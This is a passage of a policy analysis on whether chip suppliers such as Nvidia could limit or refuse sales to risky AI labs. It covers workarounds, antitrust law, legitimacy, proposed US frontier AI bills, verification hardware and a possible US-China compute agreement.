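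*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that developers with more computing also benefit from better methods, so they are likely to stay ahead. Governments could then concentrate on the most capable models at any given time. This is convincing for risks that come from being first, such as using a new model to automate AI research. It is less convincing for a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, which remains even after other models have become better. In that case, control over chips mainly gives society time to prepare.

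Limiting chips would also slow the search for better methods, though perhaps not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically, and recommends combining chip limits with other measures such as legal rules.

A lab that Nvidia refused to supply could also try other suppliers. Competitors have few spare chips during the shortage, so a large lab could not quickly buy enough replacements from them. It could more easily rent Nvidia chips that cloud providers already own, so a refusal would work only if the cloud providers refused too. Chinese labs could turn to Huawei, though its output is small.

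### Competition law and legitimacy

An agreement among suppliers to refuse a customer or limit output could break competition law. The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers had argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Memory makers have particular reason to be careful, because Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating.

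A supplier acting alone has more freedom than suppliers acting together, since US law generally lets a company choose its customers. But a dominant supplier can lose that protection if it refuses customers to preserve its monopoly. If Nvidia cut off a lab that was designing its own chips, the Justice Department would reasonably ask whether safety was the real reason. Clear criteria and an outside assessment of the lab would help Nvidia show that it was. For suppliers acting together, the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Suppliers could use such an agreement to plan for an emergency with officials present.

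The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Nobody elected Nvidia's board to decide who may develop AI, and the company profits from some of the labs it would judge. Sastry and colleagues point out that society rarely trusts even governments to set the pace of a whole technology. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules regularly and giving those affected procedural safeguards. A supplier acting alone would offer fewer of these protections than a public regulator.

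This is a strong argument against suppliers setting general rules, but a weaker one against their refusing a single sale when there is clear evidence of danger, because selling the chips is also a choice that affects the public. Governments could reasonably set the standard and hear appeals, while suppliers provide sales records and carry out refusals. In an emergency, suppliers could act first if a public body reviewed the decision within days.

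### Duties that the law might impose

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would place their main duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check advanced models, and the MONITOR Act would also require approval before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

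The SAFE AI Act comes closest to affecting chip sales. It would let officials require a developer to accept limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power. Nvidia might then sell fewer chips, even though the act would place no duty on it. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

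The Chip Security Act would lead to requirements for exported chips but does not cover what a legal buyer does with them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed even this measure in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Suppliers would probably object even more strongly to a duty to monitor training.

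The US government already has one way to involve suppliers without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests it could hire Nvidia to develop verification hardware and use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritize that work. This would speed up the development of attestation, but customers would still need a reason to accept chips that can be used to monitor them.

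An agreement between the United States and China could give chip suppliers much broader duties. Under the system Barnett describes, both countries would ban training runs above a certain size, and new chips would go only to monitored data centres. Nvidia and TSMC would presumably have to account for every advanced chip they made, and Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC would have to do the same in China. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept such intrusive inspections today, but he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.
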